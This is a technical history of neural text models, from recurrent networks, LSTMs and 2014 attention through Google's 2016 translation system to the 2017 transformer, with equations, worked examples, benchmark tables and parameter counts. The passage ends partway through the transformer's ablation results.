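# The transformer from 2017 to GPT-3 (2020), and how deep learning reached mass use

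## Neural networks for text before 2017

The transformer is a neural network architecture for processing sequences, mainly text. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in June 2017 and tested it mainly on machine translation. It replaced recurrent networks, which Google Translate was already using by 2016, and attention, one of its main parts, came from them. OpenAI, an American AI company, then used the transformer for language models, programs that continue a piece of text, and made them larger each year. GPT-3, presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could attempt many tasks from a written instruction or a few examples. OpenAI sold developers access to it, and in November 2022 opened ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, to the public.

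### Parameters, tokens and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are stored in matrices. A layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result. The next layer does the same with that output. Deep learning means training networks with many such layers.

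The parameters start out random. At each training step the computer runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error as a single number, the loss, and works out by calculus how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

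Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, adjusted 384 million parameters this way, using 12 million pairs of English and French sentences in batches of 128. Training took about ten days.

Text must be converted into numbers before a neural network can process it. A program first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The translation networks of 2014 used whole words, keeping the most frequent ones (30,000 to 160,000 per language) and replacing all others with a single marker for "unknown", which was a particular problem for names. Google's translation system of 2016 used pieces of words instead. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which "feud" is split into "fe" and "ud",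 while "makers" stays whole. A vocabulary of 8,000 to 32,000 pieces covered practically all words. Each token has its own vector of parameters, called its embedding (1,000 numbers long in Sutskever's network), and training adjusts the embeddings along with the network's other parameters.

A language model then predicts the next token. Its last layer produces a raw score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

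$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The results are always positive and add to 1. The loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that came next, so a model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 1/100 has a loss of 4.6. Many papers report perplexity, $e^{\text{loss}}$, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. A translation network makes the same kind of prediction, with the sentence to be translated as an extra input.

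Researchers count the arithmetic in FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. Multiplying a vector of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes about a million of each, or 2 million FLOP. Most of this work runs on GPUs, chips first made for computer graphics, which have thousands of small arithmetic units working at the same time. Keeping those units supplied is hard because fetching a parameter from memory takes far longer than multiplying by it. A GPU uses each fetched parameter only once when it multiplies a matrix by one vector, but 128 times when it multiplies the matrix by 128 vectors together. Large matrix multiplications therefore run near the chip's full speed, while a long chain of small ones leaves most of the chip idle.

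Translation was the main testing ground for these networks, partly because it stands for a much wider class of problems. Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, points out that any computer program at all turns one sequence into another. The usual yardstick was BLEU, a score that IBM researchers introduced in 2002. It compares the machine's output with a human translation and finds the share $p_n$ of the output's runs of $n$ words that also occur in the human version, for $n$ from one to four:

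$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor $B$ drops below 1 when the output is shorter than the human translation. BLEU measures how well the words match, which is only a rough guide to whether the meaning matches. When Wu and colleagues trained their system further to raise its BLEU score directly, the score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but human raters scored the translations 4.46 before and 4.44 after, on a scale from 0 to 6. A BLEU difference of a point or less is therefore weak evidence that one system translates better than another.

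### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

Word order matters in translation. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) illustrates this with "Scientist killed by raging virus" and "Virus killed by raging scientist", which contain exactly the same words. A recurrent network deals with order by going through the sentence one token at a time and carrying a vector forward, the hidden state $h$:

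$$h_t = \sigma(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1})$$

The embedding of the current token is $x_t$, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The network uses the same two matrices at every step, so it can process a sentence of any length. The last hidden state depends on every token before it.

The term $h_{t-1}$ forces the network to process tokens in order. A computer can work out $W_x x_t$ for all the tokens at once, but it cannot compute $W_h h_{t-1}$ until the previous step has finished. A 50-word sentence therefore needs 50 steps in sequence, however many processors are free. Engineers filled their GPUs by running many sentences in parallel. Sutskever and colleagues also sorted sentences by length, which doubled their speed, because short sentences in a batch otherwise wasted computation while long ones finished. One GPU processed about 1,700 words a second. Eight GPUs, with the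 network's layers spread across them, processed 6,300, less than four times as many.

Learning suffers from the same chain. The gradient has to travel backwards through every step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, then after 50 steps about half a percent of the signal is left; if it is 1.1, the signal has grown more than a hundredfold. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 thesis in Munich, and in 1997 he and his former supervisor Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM (long short-term memory) as a remedy. An LSTM carries a second vector, the memory cell $c$. In the form that Google later used, with the hidden state written as $h$, it works like this:

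$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot c_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors number by number. The network computes the gates $f$, $i$ and $o$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, from the current token and the previous hidden state. They control, respectively, how much old memory to keep, how much of the new content $\tilde{c}_t$ to write and how much of the memory to output. Where $f$ stays close to 1, the memory passes through nearly unchanged, and so does the gradient on its way back. This made it possible to learn from long sentences, but an LSTM still has to finish step $t-1$ before it can start step $t$.

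### A whole sentence in one vector

In 2014 groups at Google and in Montreal built complete translators out of two recurrent networks. The first, the encoder, reads the source sentence and passes only its final state, a vector, to the second, the decoder. The decoder is a language model that starts from this vector and produces the translation word by word, taking each word as its next input, until it produces an end marker. In Sutskever's version the vector held 8,000 numbers, regardless of the sentence's length.

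The Montreal group found that translation quality fell quickly as sentences got longer. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) reported a BLEU score of 20.99 on English sentences of 10 to 20 words and 13.92 on sentences of all lengths. Moses, a conventional system that assembled translations from a statistical table of phrases, scored 32.00 and 33.30 respectively. A neural model translated a 44-word sentence about reconciling access to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools into a French remark about the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection company.

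Cho and colleagues suspected that a fixed-size vector had too little room for a long, complicated sentence. This was plausible, but their experiment could not settle it because they had trained the network only on sentences of up to 30 words. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reports the same weakness beyond about 20 words, and found it worst for sentences longer than those in training. Its remedy was to cut long sentences into clauses and translate each one separately.

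Sutskever and colleagues found that their LSTM no longer had trouble with long sentences when they fed in the source sentence backwards. Perplexity fell from 5.8 to 4.7 and BLEU rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Their explanation was that reversal puts the first words of the source close to the first words of the translation, which gives the gradient a few short paths to start learning from. The vector was the same size in both cases, so at least part of the trouble with long sentences came from training the network. Averaging the predictions of five such networks raised BLEU to 34.81, compared with 33.30 for the phrase-based system.

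### Attention in 2014

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, got rid of the single vector. Their encoder consists of two recurrent networks, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. At each source word $j$ it joins their two states into a vector $h_j$, which describes the sentence with an emphasis on the neighbourhood of that word. The decoder keeps all of these vectors. Before it produces word $i$ of the translation, it scores every source word, turns the scores into weights with a softmax and takes the weighted sum:

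$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The vector $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's state after the previous word, and $v$, $W$ and $U$ are parameters. The score $e_{ij}$ is high where source word $j$ is useful for the next word of the translation. The decoder then takes the sum $c_i$ and the previous word as input. Since every operation is smooth, gradient descent can train the scoring along with the rest of the network, and nobody has to mark which English word corresponds to which French one.

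The weights learned in training made linguistic sense. For "European Economic Area", the network skipped ahead to "Area" to produce "zone", then moved back one word at a time for the adjectives. For "the man", it put weight on both words while producing "l'", which is useful because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

Bahdanau and colleagues compared the attention design with the fixed-vector design on long sentences, training both on the same 348 million words. They trained each design twice, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. Each network had 1,000 hidden units and trained for about five days. The researchers also trained one attention network for much longer.

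| System | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all test sentences | BLEU, sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| Attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Fixed vector | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Attention, longer training | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses (phrase-based) | – | 33.30 | 35.63 |

The attention network trained on sentences of up to 30 words beat the fixed-vector network trained on sentences of up to 50. The fixed-vector networks' scores dropped steeply as sentences got longer, while the attention network trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The fixed-vector network translated this to mean "based on his state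 of health", while the attention network translated it correctly. Extra training did not explain the gain. In about 110 hours on the same type of GPU, the fixed-vector network made 600,000 updates to its parameters and the attention network made 288,000.

The attention network also had a second encoder that read the sentence backward, which may account for some of the nine-point difference. Sutskever's best single network, which had no attention, scored 30.59 on the same test set, above the 28.45 in the table, though it was much larger and had a bigger vocabulary. Attention let a modest network handle long sentences, but it was not the only way to do so. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports that a neural system with attention still did worse than a phrase-based one on sentences of 60 or more word pieces, and that beyond 80 its translations were about 14 percent too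 short.

Bahdanau and colleagues noted a drawback of their method, which is that the network has to compute a score for every pair of a source word and a target word. A 40-word sentence with a 40-word translation requires 1,600 scores. They thought this was harmless for translation but might be an obstacle in other tasks. It became a central computational burden for the transformer, which relies on self-attention and so computes scores between the positions of a single sequence.

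### Google Translate in 2016

Within two years Google had put this design into a product. Its system had eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, with attention between them, and one English-to-French network took 96 GPUs about six days to train. The step-by-step processing of recurrent layers constrained the design. Wu and colleagues would have liked encoder layers that read in both directions, but the layer above each one could not start until both passes were complete, so they used only one, at the bottom. Running the trained network was also slow. Translating 6,003 sentences took 1,322 seconds on ordinary processors and 3,028 seconds on a GPU, partly because data had to move between the GPU and its host computer at every step. Google's own chip, the TPU, took 384 seconds using lower-precision arithmetic.

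Human raters compared the new system with the old phrase-based one and with human translators, using 500 sentences for each direction of translation. From Chinese to English, the old system scored 3.69 out of 6, the new one 4.26 and the humans 4.64. From English to Spanish, the scores were 4.89, 5.43 and 5.50. Google loosely described this as a 60 percent reduction in errors. The raters scored quality and did not count errors, and the percentage is the share of the gap between the old system and the human translators that the new system closed. The test sentences were fairly simple and were taken in isolation from Wikipedia and news sites.

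Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, announced on 27 September that Google's neural translation system now handled every Chinese-to-English request in the Translate apps, about 18 million translations a day. They warned that it still dropped words and garbled names. Later that year, *Found in translation* reported that Google had extended the system to translation between English and eight other languages, which made up more than 35 percent of all requests, and that businesses could use it in their own software through an API. In April, before the change, Google had counted more than 500 million users and over 100 billion words a day. If the requests in those eight languages were average in length, recurrent networks were soon translating roughly 35 billion words a day.

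So deep learning for text had reached mass use, and even had a commercial API, before the transformer existed. But the network could only translate Chinese into English, and many users had no reason to notice that the software had changed.

### The claim for 1991

Schmidhuber argues that the transformer itself is much older than 2017. Schmidhuber, in *Munich 1991*, an essay of June 2026, calls a network from his technical report of 26 March 1991 "the first kind of Transformer". In that report one network, the slow one, learns by gradient descent to change the parameters of another, the fast one, while the input is still coming in. The fast network's parameters ("fast weights") thus work as a memory. In one variant the slow network produces two vectors at each step, which today's papers call a key $k$ and a value $v$, and adds their product to the fast weight matrix. To read from the memory,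 the system multiplies the matrix by a third vector, the query $q$:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = W_t q_t$$

Thirty years later Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that this matches a simplified kind of attention. If the memory starts empty, $W_t$ is just the sum of everything written so far, and the brackets can move:

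$$y_t = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} v_j k_j^\top\Big) q_t = \sum_{j \le t} v_j\, (k_j^\top q_t)$$

On the right-hand side, each earlier position $j$ receives a score, $k_j^\top q_t$, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by those scores. This is attention without the softmax, which researchers now call linear attention. One of the people who proved the equivalence also claims priority, but the algebra is short enough for anyone to check.

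With softmax, each attention weight depends on the exponential of a key and a query together, so the terms can't be regrouped. The model has to keep every key and value it has seen, and its memory grows with the text. The 1991 matrix, which doesn't use softmax, has a fixed size. This reduces computation on long inputs, as Schmidhuber stresses, but stored items start to interfere with one another once there are too many, a limit the 2021 paper derives. In that paper's experiments, linear attention did worse than softmax attention, with a BLEU score of 26.8 against 27.7 and a language-modelling perplexity of 38.3 against 34.1. To reduce the interference, the paper proposed an update rule that takes account of what the memory already holds before writing to it. The fast-weight idea also covers more than linear transformers. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers*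 (2021) treats the linear transformer as the case in which the fast network is one simple linear layer.

Two formulas can match without one having led to the other. Bahdanau and colleagues named Alex Graves's 2013 system for generating handwriting as the closest relative of their method. They cited Hochreiter's thesis and the LSTM, but nothing on fast weights. The newsletter writer akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, accepts the mathematical ancestry but credits the 2017 paper with a particular combination of parts and a training recipe that suited the hardware and worked on real text. That seems about right. Schmidhuber has a strong case for having published the core of linear attention in 1991, but a much weaker one for the transformer as a whole, because the architecture that Google published, and that OpenAI later scaled up, kept the softmax and the growing memory.

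## The transformer of June 2017, step by step

In June 2017, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. It keeps the encoder and decoder of earlier translation networks but has no recurrent layers. The encoder and decoder are each a stack of six layers that combine attention with small feed-forward networks.

Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the eight authors, explained the idea to a wider audience that August in *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017). He used the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", in which the reader can't tell until the last word whether "bank" means a riverside or a business. A translator into German has to choose between "Ufer" and "Bank". The sizes below are for the base model, the smaller of the paper's two models.

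### Embeddings and positions

The encoder first looks up the embedding of each token. If each of the nine words is one token, the result is a table with nine rows and 512 columns. The model's width, $d_{\text{model}}$, is 512, and every layer's input and output vectors have this width.

Unlike a recurrent network, self-attention compares all the tokens with one another at once and has no built-in order. If someone shuffled the nine rows, the output rows would come out shuffled in the same way and otherwise unchanged, so the encoder could not tell apart two sentences made of the same words in a different order. The model therefore adds a second vector to each embedding, the position encoding, which depends only on the token's place in the sentence:

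$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d_{\text{model}}}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d_{\text{model}}}}\right)$$

Here $pos$ is the position and $i$ numbers the 256 pairs of columns. The first pair completes a cycle about every 6.3 positions, and the last about every 60,000. Pairs with short cycles distinguish neighbouring tokens, while those with long cycles distinguish distant parts of a long text.

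Sines and cosines also have a convenient property. If $\omega$ is the frequency of one pair, then

$$\sin(\omega(pos+k)) = \sin(\omega\, pos)\cos(\omega k) + \cos(\omega\, pos)\sin(\omega k)$$

For a fixed distance $k$, the factors $\cos(\omega k)$ and $\sin(\omega k)$ are constants, so one matrix can turn the encoding of any position into the encoding of the position $k$ tokens later. Vaswani and colleagues guessed that this would make it easy for the model to learn rules such as "look at the previous word". They also tried position vectors learned during training and got nearly identical results. They preferred the sines because the formula also covers positions beyond the longest training sentence, but reported no experiment on such sentences.

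### Queries, keys and values

Each encoder layer begins with self-attention. It multiplies every token's vector $x$ by three matrices of parameters to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q = xW^Q, \qquad k = xW^K, \qquad v = xW^V$$

Loosely, a position's query describes what information would be useful there, its key describes what kind of information it holds, and its value is the information itself. These roles arise because training adjusts the three matrices to reduce the loss, not because anyone assigns them by hand.

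To update the vector for "bank", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, including "bank" itself. (A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results.) It divides these scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the keys, turns them into weights with a softmax and adds up the values using those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens as the rows of three matrices, the whole operation fits on one line:

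$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For the nine-token sentence, $QK^\top$ is a 9 × 9 table of scores, and the softmax works on each row separately. Bahdanau's attention of 2014 used a small neural network to compute each score. The dot product is much faster and uses less memory, because it can be computed by matrix multiplication, which chip makers and programmers have worked hard to speed up.

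A small example shows the arithmetic. Let the keys have four numbers, let the query for "bank" be (1, 1, 1, 1), and ignore all but three of the other tokens:

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight | Weight without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| crossing | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| the | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

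The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 is 0.67. If the values are (1, 0) for "river", (0, 1) for "crossing" and (1, 1) for "the", the output is

$$0.67 \cdot (1,0) + 0.24 \cdot (0,1) + 0.09 \cdot (1,1) = (0.76,\ 0.33)$$

The new vector for "bank" comes mostly from "river". Uszkoreit reported that the team's English-to-French model, given the full sentence, linked "bank" to "river" in a single step.

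### Why the scores are divided by √d_k

Without the division, "river" gets 0.87 of the weight instead of 0.67, and the other two tokens share the remaining 0.13. The effect is mild with four numbers per key but grows with the length of the keys. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, each product has variance 1 and the sum of $d_k$ products has variance $d_k$. A typical dot product is then about $\sqrt{d_k}$ in size. The base model's keys have 64 numbers, so differences of 8 between scores are common.

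If two tokens' scores differ by 8, the softmax gives the higher-scoring token a weight of 0.9997. Raising its score slightly changes that weight at a rate of only 0.0003 per unit, so gradient descent gets almost no signal for adjusting the scores. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces the difference to 1 and the weight to 0.73. The weight then changes at a rate of about 0.025 per unit of the original score, roughly 70 times as fast.

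Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this explanation was correct. They based it on other researchers' earlier finding that Bahdanau's kind of scoring beat unscaled dot products when the keys were long, and they did not report training a transformer without the division. The arithmetic makes their explanation plausible, at least at the start of training, when the numbers in queries and keys are still close to random.

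### Several heads

One attention operation produces one weighted average per token. That is a limitation, because "bank" may need "river" to settle its meaning and "at" to settle its grammatical role, and a single average blends the two. The base model therefore runs eight attention operations side by side in each layer. These are the heads. Each has its own three matrices, which shrink the 512 numbers of a token's vector to queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. The layer joins the eight outputs into one vector of 8 × 64 = 512 numbers and multiplies it by a further matrix:

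$$\text{MultiHead} = \text{Concat}(\text{head}_1, \dots, \text{head}_8)\,W^O$$

Because each head works on short vectors, eight of them cost about as much as one head of full width.

The authors drew diagrams of the attention weights to see what individual heads had learned. In the fifth of the six encoder layers, many heads connected the verb "making" with the distant words "more difficult". Two others seemed to link "its" to the noun it stood for. Uszkoreit showed a similar case with two sentences, one where "it" means an animal and one where it means a street. The two nouns have different genders in French, so the translator has to know which one is meant. One head put more weight on the right noun each time, and the transformer translated both sentences correctly, which Google Translate at the time did not. But the authors picked these cases by hand, and a diagram of weights shows only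 where a head gets its information, not whether later layers use it.

### Feed-forward networks, residual connections and normalisation

After attention has moved information between positions, a feed-forward network processes each position separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The first matrix expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, the $\max$ sets every negative number to zero, and the second matrix reduces the result back to 512. All positions in a layer share two matrices, but each layer has its own pair. In this step, the model can turn a blend of "bank" and "river" into numbers that represent a riverside.

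The model doesn't replace a token's vector with the output of attention or of the feed-forward network. It adds the output to the old vector and then normalises the sum:

$$x \leftarrow \text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Sublayer}(x))$$

The addition is a residual connection. Each step only has to learn a correction to its input, and the gradient can travel back through the addition without passing through the step's matrices. This protects the gradient through the stack of layers, much as an LSTM's memory cell protects it along the sentence.

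Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so (2, 4, 6, 8) becomes about (−1.3, −0.4, 0.4, 1.3). Learned parameters then rescale and shift each number. This keeps the vectors at a similar scale through all the layers, however large the corrections are. GPT-2 and GPT-3 later normalised the input to each step instead of the sum.

### The encoder, the decoder and the mask

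An encoder layer consists of self-attention followed by the feed-forward network, each with a residual connection and normalisation. Six such layers turn the nine embeddings into nine vectors, each describing one word in its context. Each token's vector can include information from every other token, to its left or right, so the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" from the first layer on.

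Each decoder layer has an extra attention step in the middle, which serves the same purpose as Bahdanau's attention. Its queries come from the decoder, and its keys and values come from the encoder's final output.

The decoder's own self-attention needs a restriction. Suppose the correct German translation begins "Ich kam am Ufer". In training, the decoder receives this whole sentence at once, shifted by one place, so that the position holding "am" has to predict "Ufer". With unrestricted attention it could copy the answer from the next position and learn nothing about translation. The decoder therefore sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. For three tokens the scores look like this:

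$$\begin{pmatrix} s_{11} & -\infty & -\infty \\ s_{21} & s_{22} & -\infty \\ s_{31} & s_{32} & s_{33} \end{pmatrix}$$

The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so a hidden token gets no weight, and the remaining weights in each row still add up to 1. With this mask, one pass over a sentence of 20 tokens trains the model on 20 predictions, each using only the earlier tokens.

At the top of the decoder, a matrix and a softmax produce the next-token probabilities, as in the earlier networks, over a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The base model saves parameters by using the same matrix for its input embeddings. The mask allows parallel training, but when the trained model translates, it has no finished translation to take as input, so it still generates one token at a time, as the recurrent decoders did.

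### The decoder on its own

GPT models use only the decoder half of the transformer. Liu, Saleh and colleagues introduced this form in January 2018 in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*. They trained models to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its cited sources and web search results. The Google team included Noam Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser, who had also co-written the transformer paper. Their training set had about 1.9 million articles, and the source texts often ran to tens of thousands of words.

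They dropped the encoder, and with it the attention step that connected the two halves. This removed almost half the parameters. Then they joined the source text and the article into one sequence, with a special token between them, and trained the decoder to predict every next token:

$$(m^1, \dots, m^n,\ \delta,\ y^1, \dots, y^\eta)$$

Here $m$ is the source text, $\delta$ the separator and $y$ the article. To use the model, they gave it everything up to the separator and let it generate the article. A model designed for translation now worked as a language model, and the text alone defined the task. A GPT-3 prompt plays the same role as the source text here.

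Liu and colleagues measured a benefit when the inputs were long. They scored the articles with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a text's wording and word order overlap with those of a human-written text.

| Model | Input tokens | Loss | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 500 | 5.05 | 12.7 |
| Transformer, encoder and decoder | 500 | 2.47 | 34.2 |
| Transformer, decoder only | 4,000 | 2.22 | 33.6 |
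| Decoder only, compressed attention | 11,000 | 2.05 | 36.2 |

The encoder-decoder model failed to learn with inputs of 2,000 tokens, while the decoder kept improving up to 4,000, where the GPU ran out of memory. To handle longer inputs, the team alternated layers that attended only within blocks of 256 tokens with layers that merged every three keys and values into one. The decoder had a lower loss but did not score higher on ROUGE-L than the encoder-decoder model had with 500 tokens, so the experiment is not evidence that a decoder writes better when both can handle the input. The LSTM's poor result means little because that network had only two layers of 128 units each.

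### Counting the parameters

A decoder-only layer has just two parts with large matrices, so its parameters are easy to count. The width is $d$ and the number of heads is $h$.

In the attention part, each head has a query matrix of size $d \times d/h$. The $h$ heads together have $h \cdot d \cdot d/h = d^2$ query parameters, and the same number each for keys and values. The matrix $W^O$ that combines the heads adds another $d^2$, for a total of $4d^2$. The feed-forward network is four times as wide in the middle as at its ends, so its two matrices have $d \cdot 4d$ and $4d \cdot d$ parameters, or $8d^2$ together. A model with $n$ layers therefore has about

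$$N \approx 12\, n\, d^2$$

parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this formula as their measure of model size. It leaves out the embeddings as well as the small vectors in the normalisation and feed-forward steps. The softmax and the table of attention scores have no parameters, so the count doesn't depend on the length of the text. For each token, the model uses each parameter in these matrices in one multiplication and one addition, which gives about $2N$ FLOP per token, plus the cost of the attention scores.

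The formula closely matches the published sizes of the 2017 models after one adjustment. Each decoder layer has $16d^2$ parameters because it has a second set of attention matrices for attending to the encoder. In the base model, the encoder has 6 × 12 × 512², or 18.9 million, parameters, and the decoder has 6 × 16 × 512², or 25.2 million. The shared embeddings add about 37,000 × 512, or 18.9 million. The total is 63 million, compared with the 65 million that Vaswani and colleagues report. For their larger model, the same calculation gives 214 million, compared with a reported 213 million. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers of width 12,288, the formula gives 174 billion of its 175 billion parameters.

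Doubling the number of layers doubles the parameter count, while doubling the width quadruples it. The feed-forward network holds two thirds of a layer's parameters. Many newer models have three matrices in that network instead of two, but they often narrow its middle from four times the width of the ends to 8/3 times. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that the network's parameter count then stays the same, since 3 × 8/3 and 2 × 4 both equal 8.

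### The translation experiment

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on the two standard translation tasks of the time. The English-German data had about 4.5 million sentence pairs and the English-French data had 36 million. Besides the base model, they trained a big one with a width of 1,024, a feed-forward width of 4,096, 16 heads and 213 million parameters. They trained both on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. Each training step used about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. The base model took 100,000 steps of 0.4 seconds each, or about 12 hours, and the big model took 300,000 steps of one second each, or 3.5 days.

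During training, the step size rose steadily over the first 4,000 steps and then shrank in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. Dropout set a random tenth of the numbers at certain points in the network to zero at each training step (three tenths in the big English-German model), which keeps a network from memorising its training data. Label smoothing trained the model to put a little probability on wrong tokens. After training, the team averaged the parameters from the last few saved copies of the model. To translate, they kept the four most promising partial translations at each step instead of only the best one.

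The table compares the transformer with GNMT, Google's LSTM translator of 2016; MoE, an LSTM network that uses different parts of itself for different inputs; and ConvS2S, a convolutional network, which processes a sentence by sliding small filters along it. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks.

| Model | BLEU, English-German | Training FLOP | BLEU, English-French | Training FLOP |
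|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.0 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

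On English-German, the base model beat every earlier system, ensembles included, with about a third of the compute of the least compute-intensive one. Its lead over the best ensemble was just under one BLEU point, which is weak evidence that it translated better. The big model's lead of two points is more convincing. The big model used as much compute as the single GNMT network and more than twice as much as the single ConvS2S network, but less than an ensemble of either.

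On English-French, the base model scored lower than all of these systems. This pair had eight times as much training data, and a model of this size probably could not make full use of it in half a day of training. The big model's score differs between versions of the paper. The 2017 conference proceedings give 41.0, the figure in the table. The revised online version of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives 41.8 in its abstract and results table but still has 41.0 in the running text. Vaswani, Bengio and colleagues (2018), in *Tensor2Tensor for Neural Machine Translation*, give 41.8 throughout. A score of 41.0 puts the big model narrowly above the best single network but below both ensembles, while 41.8 puts it above them all. The big model used less than a quarter of the compute of any single rival on this task.

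The FLOP figures are rough. The authors multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed speed for each type of GPU, so time that a chip spent waiting counts as arithmetic. The table therefore compares how much hardware the systems occupied more than how much they calculated. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the gradient. At that rate, the base model needed roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a third of the published figure.

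For other researchers, though, the hardware mattered most. Kaiser (2017) announced in *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library* that anyone could download the team's code, and that a small transformer reached 24.9 BLEU on English-German after one day on a single GPU. GNMT had taken a day on 96 GPUs to reach 24.6. Those GPUs were older and slower, so the difference in computation was smaller than 96 to 1, but a research group with one graphics card could now train a translator that matched, on this benchmark, the one Google had built the year before. The team reported only BLEU scores, without the human ratings that Google had collected for GNMT.

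The architecture also showed a first sign of working outside translation. The revised paper describes a four-layer transformer that learned to break English sentences into their grammatical parts. Trained on only 40,000 example sentences, it scored 91.3 out of 100, against 91.7 for the best specialised system trained on the same data. With about 17 million more sentences, most of them analysed by other programs, it scored 92.7, behind two earlier systems that scored 93.0 and 93.3. According to Kaiser, adapting the translation model to this task took a few days, and the good results came within a week.

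### Changing one part at a time

The team retrained the base model with one change at a time to find out which parts mattered. The scores are for English-to-German translation, but on different sentences from the main test, so they can be compared only with one another.

| Change to the base model | Perplexity | BLEU | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (8 heads, keys of 64 numbers) | 4.92 | 25.8 | 65 |
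| 1 head | 5.29 | 24.9 | 65 |
| 4 heads | 5.00 | 25.5 | 65 |
| 16 heads | 4.91 | 25.8 | 65 |
| 32 heads | 5.01 | 25.4 | 65 |
| Keys of 32 numbers | 5.01 | 25.4 | 60 |
| Keys of 16 numbers | 5.16 | 25.1 | 58 |
| Learned position vectors | 4.92 | 25.7 | 65 |
| 2 layers instead of 6 | 6.11 | 23.7 | 36 |
| 8 layers | 4.88 | 25.5 | 80 |
| Feed-forward width 1,024 | 5.12 | 25.4 | 53 |
| Feed-forward width 4,096 | 4.75 | 26.2 | 90 |
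| No dropout | 5.77 | 24.6 | 65 |
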